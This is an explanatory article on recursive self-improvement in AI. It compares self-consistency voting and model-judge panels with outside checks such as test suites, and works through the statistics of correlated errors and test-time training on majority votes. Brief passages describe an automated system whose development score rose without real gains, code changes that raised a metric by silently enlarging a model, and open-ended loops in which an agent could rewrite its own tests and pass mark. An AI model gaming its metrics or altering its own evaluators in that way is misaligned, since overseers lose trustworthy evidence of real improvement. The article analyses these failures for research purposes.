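# Human Review and Outside Tests versus a Model's Own Consensus in Recursive Self-Improvement

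## What has to be decided in a self-improving loop, and who or what can decide it?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system's improvements help produce the next round of improvements. I. J. Good discussed machines that design more capable successors in the 1960s, and in 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Today's versions use large language models, with much less proof that a change is useful. A model may train on its own answers, edit the instructions and software around it, or run experiments on how to train its successor.

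Each of these arrangements needs a way to tell better from worse. A person, a test suite or a proof checker can provide one. The model can also do it alone, for instance by answering the same question several times and checking whether the answers match. This check is easy to run and needs no answer key, but the answers can match and still be wrong.

### One round of the loop

A coding agent is a language model that fixes bugs in software projects by reading files, editing them and running commands. The prompts, tools, memory and code that make the model an agent are called its harness. Here the harness includes a page of standing instructions, which the agent may rewrite. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of agent as its example and divides each round of self-improvement into four stages.

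1. Diagnosis. The agent goes through the records of its past work and finds that it keeps submitting patches, or proposed code changes, without testing them.
2. Proposal. It drafts a new instruction: run the tests before submitting.
3. Evaluation. The agent, now under the revised instructions, attempts a held-out test, meaning tasks that it has not seen and did not use to form the proposal.
4. Implementation. If the results meet the acceptance criteria, the new page replaces the old one. Otherwise the old page stays.

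The next round starts from whichever page was kept. The process changes only the text, not the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

Real systems make similar edits. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) traces the lineage of a coding agent that began by generating code in a single turn. One early patch told the agent to inspect the existing tests and code structure before writing anything. A later patch made it run the task's tests on its finished code and repair failures, for up to five attempts.

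In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that a patch that passes its tests is evidence about only one bug. Only later tasks can provide evidence that the agent's new instruction will help with the next bug.

The gate is the step that accepts or rejects a proposed change, and different gates use different criteria. According to Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *SAGE*, the usual gate keeps any edit that raises the average score on a set of validation tasks. In the loop described in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), the agent checks its one change against a scorer that the researchers provide, then commits the change to Git, a version-control system. Each session starts from the last commit, so uncommitted work is lost.

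Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, built a gate that accepts or rejects edits without testing performance. One frozen model solves a batch of 60 tasks, reads the full records and scores, and then edits the harness that runs it, including the system prompt. The gate accepts the new version if the edits stay inside the harness, change something besides the notes, keep within a limit on added lines, and let the program complete one run with a mock model. Outside evidence therefore affects which edits the model proposes, but not whether they are accepted. Two of the four models that Xu tried this way, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gained about five points on held-out tasks. A third, GPT-5.6 Luna, ended with a harness that scored below the 49-line program it started from, a decline the gate could not detect.

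### Four kinds of decision

A self-improving pipeline needs other judgements besides whether to keep or discard an edit. If the company behind the coding agent also trains the model's weights, lets the model run experiments, and sells it, four decisions come up.

One decision is which answer to reward in training. The agent produces several answers to a question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This decision recurs many thousands of times in a run, so people can't make it each time.

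*Which change to keep.* This is the gate just described. A run may include only five or ten of these decisions, but each accepted edit affects everything the agent does afterwards, including the edits it proposes next.

Somebody has to decide which research results to believe, such as whether an experiment supports the agent's claim that requiring tests raised its success rate by six points. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu, describes a benchmark in which coding agents carried out whole research projects. Automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers who also examined the underlying artifacts, and human reviewers after them, found that assessment too favorable.

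The company decides which model to deploy to its customers. Such decisions are rare, and a mistake affects people outside the laboratory.

The four can go wrong separately. Chen and colleagues report that an autonomous system ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks. Its development score, which it used to choose among candidates, rose to record highs while performance on the external target did not change. The system detected this and began to count a high development score against a candidate. If it had kept relying on that score, the error would have affected each later choice of what to keep.

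### Consensus signals and outside checks

Two kinds of evidence can settle these decisions. A consensus signal comes from the model itself and can be a majority vote over its samples, its confidence, or approval by copies of it. An outside check is evidence that the model did not produce and cannot alter, such as a test run, a proof check, a measurement or a human judgement.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, make nearly the same distinction for training rewards, which they call intrinsic and external. Some intrinsic rewards measure certainty, such as how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on one next word, and others measure agreement across several attempts. External rewards need no human labels either, if the task is easier to check than to do. For example, finding the integral of a function can be hard, but checking a proposed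 integral takes only a little arithmetic at sample points. Their main argument for external rewards is that a compiler does not become a weaker checker as the model improves.

Whether a check is independent of the agent depends on who controls the evidence. If a coding agent writes both a patch and its tests, the tests can be executed, but they are still based on the agent's own reading of the bug. Chen and colleagues note that model-written tests tend to share the faults of the code they accompany. A test suite written by the project's maintainers, in a directory the agent cannot edit, is an outside check. The same distinction applies to judges, which are language models that score or approve an output. Approval by a copy of the agent is consensus. A different model gives more independent evidence, though the two may have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the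 same questions.

### How a reward turns into learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and some procedure gives it a numerical score, called the reward. Training then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This doesn't require anyone to write worked solutions, but it does require some way to score the answers.

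In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues based the reward on whether the model's final answer matched an answer key. Over training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each answer against its siblings. The model answers one question $G$ times, the answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

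$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the $G$ rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Answers above the group's average get a positive advantage and become more likely; answers below it become less likely. As *OR Else* (2026) explains, the single value applies to every token, or word fragment, of the answer.

The formula works the same way wherever the rewards come from. Suppose the coding agent has to predict what a function returns for a given input, and answers eight times. Five answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 9. An outside check runs the function, gets 15, and rewards the two correct answers with 1 and the rest with 0. A majority vote instead makes 12 the pseudo-label, an answer from the model itself that training treats as correct.

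| Answer | Times given | Advantage if running the function sets the reward | Advantage if the vote sets the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 15 (right) | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The same eight answers and formula push the model towards 15 under one reward and away from it under the other. When the majority is right, the vote pushes the model towards the correct answer and takes no extra work to obtain. If all eight answers had been 12, each reward would have scored them all equally. The advantages then vanish, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, and the model learns nothing from the question. Repeated training on votes can also end in collapse, with accuracy falling while the reward keeps rising.

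### A ranking of signals

Chen and colleagues arrange the available signals in four levels, from most to least reliable.

| Level | What it would be for the coding agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | A proof checker confirms that a patched sorting routine always returns a sorted list | Few tasks have a formal statement to prove |
| Execution feedback | The project's test suite runs on the patch | Passing tests does not establish correctness |
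| Learned judges | Another model reads the patch and scores it | The judge's own competence sets the limit |
| The model's own confidence or consistency | The agent is sure of the patch, or keeps producing the same one | It is the easiest signal to game |

From here on, "verifier" is used more widely to mean any program that checks an output by rule, execution or proof, which covers the top two levels of the table. Lower levels are less reliable but cover more, since almost anything can have a confidence score and very little software has a proof. Many outside checks are also one-sided. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the checkers available in realistic settings can often reject a visible failure reliably without being able to certify that an output is correct. For example, a check that rejects any patch that crashes can still pass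 a faulty patch that runs.

Across the papers they surveyed, Chen and colleagues find that the systems with the strongest demonstrated self-improvement tend to use signals from higher up. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. That caution is warranted because the studies differ in tasks, models and budgets, and easy-to-run verifiers are concentrated in code and mathematics. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a good signal from the effect of a subject that is easy to check. More direct evidence comes from the Mirror Loop study, which they cite. Models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of informational change per round fell by 55%. Adding one verification step in the third round made it rise again.

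*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, ELITE, that fits the pattern less well. In each round the agent writes seven modifications of itself, reads the resulting code, and combines the parts that seem compatible, without ever seeing how any version performs on tasks. Its score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering problems, still rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two rival methods that used task results to guide the search reached 86.7% and 88.3%. So a model's own reading of its code, which is near the bottom of the ranking, worked almost as well as execution feedback.

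It did not do so alone, because ELITE also runs fixed checks that a new version compiles, loads and can carry out a basic run. Without these checks, the final score averaged 59.4%, slightly worse than with no self-improvement. One of the seven modifications that Ren and colleagues scored afterwards solved only 3.3% of the tasks, so a very weak modification can get into a loop. Plausibly, the model was good at choosing among working programs but needed something outside itself to establish that they worked. This division of labour suits coding because broken programs are easy to detect.

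### Where people come in

The four levels rank substitutes for human judgement, so they don't include people. Chen and colleagues treat human involvement separately and distinguish three degrees of it. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. For example, an engineer reads every edit to the coding agent's instructions before it takes effect. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as the test suite determines which edits are accepted, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review.

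Nearly all of the surveyed papers belong in the middle category, which can make human judgement sound more common than it is. Zhou and colleagues labelled 108 methods for self-evolving coding agents by the evidence each uses to build or select its updates. Of these, 99 use execution outcomes, 43 use model judgements and 5 use human judgements, with some methods counted more than once. People set up these loops and look at the results, but they seldom make the judgements in between.

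Self-improving loops also differ in their evaluator, meaning whatever turns a candidate into a quality signal. In *bounded* improvement, the evaluator is fixed and external. The coding agent may rewrite its instructions any number of times, but the same held-out tasks score every version. In *open-ended* improvement, the system also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement, and no fixed external evaluator remains. The agent could then replace the tasks and change the pass mark.

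A fixed benchmark may stop being a valid measure as the agent improves. For that reason, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Chen and colleagues describe, evolves its evaluators alongside its agents. This makes scores harder to compare over time. Pu and colleagues warn that once the measure can change, a higher score may reflect a change in the measure and no gain in performance.

A system can change itself deeply without changing its evaluator. Pu and colleagues describe two further variants of their coding agent. In one, the agent revises the rule that selects its training examples. In the other, it revises the procedure that produces such rules, and only this variant meets their definition of recursive self-improvement. The task objective and the acceptance criteria stay fixed in all the variants. By the test of Chen and colleagues, even the deepest variant keeps its external anchor, and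 someone can still check whether it improved.

### The routing rule

Because no loop can apply the best available check to every decision, and few can be trusted without any check, a routing rule sets which decisions the loop may settle itself and which go to an outside check. For the coding agent, a simple rule might let the agent settle the wording of an instruction when at least nine of ten sampled reviews approve. Any edit that changes when the agent runs tests would be checked on the held-out tasks, and any edit to the tests themselves or to the agent's permissions would go to an engineer.

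Such a rule can approve a bad edit (false acceptance) or refuse a good one (false rejection). Raising the threshold from nine reviews to ten will usually reduce false acceptances, but it will also either increase false rejections or send more work to the held-out tasks. It won't stop a bad edit that all ten reviews approve.

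## When does a model's agreement with itself show that it is right?

A rule that accepts an edit when nine of ten sampled reviews approve relies on an argument about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are equally accurate, decide independently and are right more often than wrong, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If nine such voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time.

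The margin matters too. For yes-or-no questions, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it leads by $d$ votes and each vote is right with probability $p$:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

If the votes are independent and each is right with probability $p = 0.7$, a 9–0 result is right 99.95% of the time, which is close to proof. A 5–4 result is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single vote. A language model's samples are seldom independent, so these figures usually don't apply to them.

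### Why voting works when errors scatter

Self-consistency is a majority vote over several answers sampled from one model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the correct answer can win the vote even when the model is right only 30% of the time, if its correct answers match and its wrong ones differ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

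*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows that the accuracy of voting depends on how often the wrong answers match each other. In one example, eight of 20 responses to a question are correct, and the vote picks the most common answer among nine responses drawn at random. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all differ, but 20.5% of the time if they all match. A single response is right 40% of the time in both cases, so a model's accuracy on single responses can't show whether voting will help.

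### What correlated errors do to a vote

Suppose that judges tend to fail on the same questions. If the errors of any two have correlation $r$, the average of $n$ votes varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) trace this correction to survey statistics, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. If nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes, then $9/(1+8r) = 2$, so $r$ is about 0.44. Adding more judges would barely help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is about 2.3 here.

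This number describes how precisely a panel measures an average, such as an error rate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) cautions that the number does not predict how often the majority is right. Predicting that requires knowing which questions the errors fall on.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model answers questions with two possible answers each. On nine-tenths of the questions, it samples the correct answer 80% of the time. The remaining tenth involve shared misconceptions, and on these it samples the correct answer only 10% of the time.

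| Votes | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy on misconceptions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 10.0% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 2.8% | 80.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 0.1% | 88.2% |
| 25 | 99.96% | nearly 0% | 89.97% |

Overall accuracy approaches but never exceeds 90%, however many samples the model draws. The samples on any one question are independent, so the correlation of about 0.22 comes entirely from mixing two kinds of question. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) likewise attributes the correlation among one model's samples to uneven difficulty, and reports measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97.

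Here, nine matching answers are wrong 24% of the time, twice the error rate of nine-vote majorities in general, because the model repeats its misconceptions more reliably than its correct answers. If it were right on ordinary questions 95% of the time instead of 80%, the error rate for unanimous votes would drop to 6%. The reliability of a unanimous vote therefore depends on how often the model repeats its correct answers and how often it repeats its misconceptions, neither of which can be determined from the vote itself.

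Bay and Yearick state that, as the number of samples grows, voting accuracy converges to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. They find that the vote settles within a few dozen samples. The chance that at least one sample is correct keeps rising with more sampling, but using that correct answer requires a verifier that can recognize it.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that a 64-vote majority had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on most of the problems. This need not lower the total score, because voting can lose at most ten percentage points on a problem that the model gets right 10% of the time, but can gain up to forty on one that it gets right 60% of the time. Leaving out the problems that voting makes worse would help, but neither agreement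 nor the entropy of the model's word choices in a few samples could identify them.

### Voting on questions that have no verifier

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked whether votes can replace a verifier when none is available. They gave five open models yes-or-no or true-or-false questions on facts, common sense, expert subjects, and events after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two temperature settings, which control how random the sampling is.

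Five rules then combined the answers. One was a majority vote, and three used the models' stated confidence or their predictions of which answer would be popular. The fifth, called "surprisingly popular", chose the answer that received more votes than the models had predicted. This can help when only a minority of the models answer correctly and those models predict that most others will answer differently.

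No rule for combining answers consistently beat a single sample, even when it pooled 125 answers from all five models. On the forecasts, every rule performed at chance. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases, so the added randomness produced little real variety.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed the models strings of 32 random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. There was no correct answer, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some agreement between models therefore comes from shared habits of answering rather than shared knowledge.

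The study used 35 expert questions and 100 of each other type, too few to rule out modest gains. On the factual questions, a majority vote raised one model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 74.0% to 79.9%, but the confidence interval ran from 72% to 88%. The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers screened out questions that leading models could answer, so models were likely to share errors on them.

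The study's yes-or-no format is a larger limit, because all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. In this respect the format is the least favorable for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider it the most favorable. Voting may do better on open-ended questions, where wrong answers can differ. The study also left out the leading closed models.

### Errors that a model repeats

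Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that voting can't fix. They call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. On trivia and science questions, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, checking for agreement may therefore catch a smaller share of their remaining mistakes.

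Detectors that look for disagreement among a model's answers did badly on self-consistent errors. One of them measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it ranked an inconsistent error as more suspicious than a correct answer 88% of the time, but a self-consistent error only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Some drop was inevitable, because self-consistent errors by definition have no variation in meaning. But detectors that use the model's internal activations also did worse on these errors, which the definition alone does not explain.

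Step-by-step reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models' answers with and without a written chain of reasoning, using the same weights for both. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with written reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

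Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were correct fell by a factor of 2.7, which roughly offset the damage to voting. A reasoning model's majority is therefore more likely to be right overall, but when it is wrong, there may be less disagreement to reveal the error. Weighting votes by confidence did not recover the difference. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests.

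Repeated reviews have the same weakness as repeated answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model provided only as much information as one to two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. Requiring a coding agent to approve its own work ten times may therefore be hardly stricter than requiring it to approve the work once.

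A model can also agree with itself across roles, by producing something and then approving it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this with ten models and 491 concepts. In one test, the model rewrote an exam question so that "none of the above" became correct, then tried to answer its own version. They compared such consistency with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after adjustment for medical exam scores.

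The relation held when comparing different models, but within one model, consistency on a concept did not predict how error-prone it was on that concept. These are observational data from only ten models, so they don't show that consistency causes mistakes. A model that tends to approve everything would also look consistent in some of the tests. Still, the data are evidence against using self-approval to find a model's weak spots.

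### Panels of different models

If one model repeats its own errors, an obvious remedy is to ask several models. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But panels of judges have been less independent than that figure suggests.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority label from 100 people. The nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

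The nine judges were still wrong less often when they all agreed, 9.1% of the time compared with 36.9% when any of them dissented. But independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of those sentences. Kohli found similar dependence between judges on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers in which judges choose the better of two responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44, the value used in the nine-judge calculation above.

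Other panels vary in size and makeup but still have few effective votes. Hossain and colleagues measured one panel of ten judges built from five open models and another made up of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
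| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports that 32 LLM judges provided only about two effective votes when the measure was agreement with a single reference label.

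A panel's advantage over a single judge depends on which judge it is compared with. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on its main task, compared with about 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best. On two related tasks, it scored 2.5 and 6.5 points below the best judge. The *SynthAVE* panel, however, outperformed every individual judge. Nobody can identify the best judge without some trusted answers, so a panel can be a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which model to trust, even if its agreement is much weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

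Models from different companies are not necessarily independent. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so mixing families helped. Kohli found a much smaller gap, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as Google's Gemini models were with each other (0.40). Pairs of one leading and one small open model had a correlation of just 0.07.

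Adding weaker judges can therefore make a panel's errors more varied, but with some loss of accuracy. On RewardBench, a mixed panel of 11 had 3.8 effective votes and scored 91.5%, while the GPT, Claude and Grok trio had 1.4 and scored 93.3%. On 300 pairs that tested safety judgements, where the strong models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the trio 68.0%. Li and colleagues improved both accuracy and diversity by replacing at most two panel members. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate but duplicated one another. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and choosing the right replacements required labelled data.

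Letting models see one another's answers creates a further problem, because a group that starts out mostly wrong often fails to correct itself. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu ran groups of agents that revised their choices after seeing their peers' votes. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right usually ended right, but those that started mostly wrong reached a correct consensus at most 32% of the time. Mixed groups scored 60–66%, below their best member's 71–77%, and increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference.

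*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes a panel of three models used in the production search-ranking system of a large online travel platform. GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 receive the same records and vote separately on which idea to try next and whether to keep or revert a code change. If they disagree on the direction, a scientist reads their reasons and breaks the tie. One model handles routine work such as writing code and scheduling jobs, where Wu and Hsieh saw no benefit that would justify paying for three.

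The automated loop added 0.083 points to the system's offline ranking metric, on top of 0.118 from an earlier human design. Wu and Hsieh ran each version once and did not compare the panel with a single model, so we can't attribute the gain to voting. They also doubt that equal votes still make sense after the release of Claude Fable 5, which they regard as stronger than its rivals, because two weaker models could outvote it on the most important decisions.

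Agreement also did not remove the need to inspect the code, because some faulty implementations improved the metric, for example by silently making the ranking model larger. The panel chose between ideas, but the loop used the metric, computed on seven days of unseen data, to determine whether they had worked. Wu and Hsieh credit the metric with contributing more to the loop than any of its agents.

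### When to overrule the majority

The majority answer is still a reasonable default. Plain voting helps in mathematics even without a verifier, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of repeated sampling there to verifiers that filter out wrong answers. In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 3.5 points for models without reasoning and by 1.1 points for reasoning models, which had less room to improve. A method that overrules the vote improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

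Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, counted both outcomes on 150 competition-mathematics questions with three open reasoning models. Each model first answered each question 16 times, and the majority answer was correct 78.4% of the time on average. Ma and Zhang then obtained eight more answers from further reasoning by the same model, from programs that it wrote and the researchers ran, or from a second model. They replaced the majority answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one.

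When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared in the 16 original responses only 43% of the time, so choosing among them would not have been enough. The table gives the net change in accuracy, in percentage points, at each level of agreement required for an override.

| Source of the eight new answers | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
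| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The net figures combine corrections with new errors, so they don't show the full damage. When five matching programs were required, overrides corrected 2.81 answers per 100 cases and turned 0.67 right answers wrong. Requiring six still corrected 2.59, with no observed harm. For a more accurate second model, raising the requirement from five to eight cut corrections from 9.04 to 0.52 per 100. A strict threshold can therefore look safe largely because it changes few answers. When all eight programs had to match, they overrode the vote on only eight distinct questions, too few to establish that unanimous overrides are reliable.

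The large gains from a better model could also simply reflect that model's own accuracy. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% by itself and 83.6% with Qwen3-30B as its helper. A vote over the same eight Qwen answers scored 84.0% without using the first model's 16 responses. For these models and questions, switching to the stronger model worked at least as well as using it to correct the weaker one.

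Corrections from a bad source can lower accuracy even in close votes, where help would be most useful. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) replaced one vote in panels of seven with another model's verdict, which can change the outcome only if a single vote decides it. In those close votes, accuracy rose by 24.2 points with one pairing of models and fell by 11.2 points when the two swapped roles. The loss shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.9 points when the panel voted on the answers themselves instead of on whether each was correct.

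Hu gives a reason why a model struggles to tell good overrides from bad ones by itself. A revision does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so blocking harmful revisions requires determining whether the original answer was right. Across six model families, the best internal signals ranked a correct answer above a wrong one between 64% and 89% of the time. These signals are useful, but a filter built on them will still block some good corrections and let some harmful ones through.

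Running a program provides information that these signals lack. Ma and Zhang ran programs written by GPT-OSS-20B and, separately, asked the model to predict what the same programs would print. Running them produced 15 overrides and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, though the overrides involved only five distinct questions. The model's predictions produced no overrides.

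## What happens when a model is trained on its own majority vote?

When training rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote, a mistaken vote changes the model's weights and can affect every later vote. If the vote only chooses an answer, the weights stay the same and the mistake affects only that answer. Training on majority votes can use any question whose answers a program can compare. Researchers disagree about why it works and how long the gains can last.

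### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a test's questions without the answers. Each round has four steps.

1. The model answers a question 64 times, with some randomness in the sampling.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
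3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the weights, using 32 of the 64 responses to save computation.

In the next round, the updated model generates new responses and a new majority vote sets the labels, so the labels change along with the model. Older self-training methods collected majority answers once, from the original model, and trained on those.

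In early results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate than the original model's majority answers from 64 votes. If it had only learned to reproduce those majority answers, its accuracy would not have exceeded theirs.

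Later work makes these gains harder to interpret. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and could complete the text of 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of the problems in training. In another, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. Some of the gain from voting may therefore come from memorized problems, or from habits that almost any reward would strengthen. But Llama-3.1-8B also improved when trained on its own majority vote, from 4.6% to 10.0% on the AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

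The method also requires answers that can match. *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) applied it to a model that handles both images and text. The 17 benchmarks included image captioning, where two good answers seldom have the same wording. The average relative gain was 0.59%, barely more than the 0.41% from a 32-sample vote without training. The same model gained 6.39% by training on practice problems it made up, choosing each answer before drawing the picture.

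### Mostly wrong labels, mostly right rewards

When training on the AIME began, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this effect a "lucky hit". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is also wrong.

Suppose a wrong answer wins the vote with a share $m$ of the responses, while the correct answer has a share $c$. Only those two groups get the wrong reward, so the share of correct rewards is $1 - m - c$. If 10 of 64 responses agree on a wrong answer, 4 are correct and the other 50 are scattered among other wrong answers, then 50 of the 64 rewards (78%) are right. Before training, the model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses, so its errors were similarly scattered. In the earlier example of predicting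 a function's output, five of eight responses gave the same wrong number, and only one reward in eight was right.

A model can learn a wrong answer even when most of its rewards are correct. When the label is wrong, the update discourages many wrong answers, but it also discourages the correct answer and encourages one wrong one. With a wrong label, the share of correct rewards also falls as training makes the responses more alike, because $m$ grows. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while agreement with the vote kept rising.

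### How repeated voting sharpens a model

He and colleagues worked out what happens to a single question when training repeats this process. They start from a common training objective, maximising the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The penalty is $b$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the response probabilities have changed, so $b$ sets the strength of the regularisation.

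The solution multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/b}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Under voting, $r$ is 1 for responses that match the majority and 0 for all others. If the majority answer has a share $p$ before the update, its share afterwards is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/b}}{p\,e^{1/b} + 1 - p}$$

The odds of the majority answer, $p/(1-p)$, grow by a factor of $e^{1/b}$ each round. All other answers shrink by the same proportion, so a correct answer that loses the vote shrinks as quickly as a nonsensical one. With $b = 1$, and starting from a wrong majority answer at 0.40 and a correct minority answer at 0.35, three rounds give the following shares.

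| Round | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the correct answer had started at 0.40, the same arithmetic would have taken it to 0.93. Training strengthens the preference the model already has, whether it is right or wrong, an effect that He et al. call sharpening.

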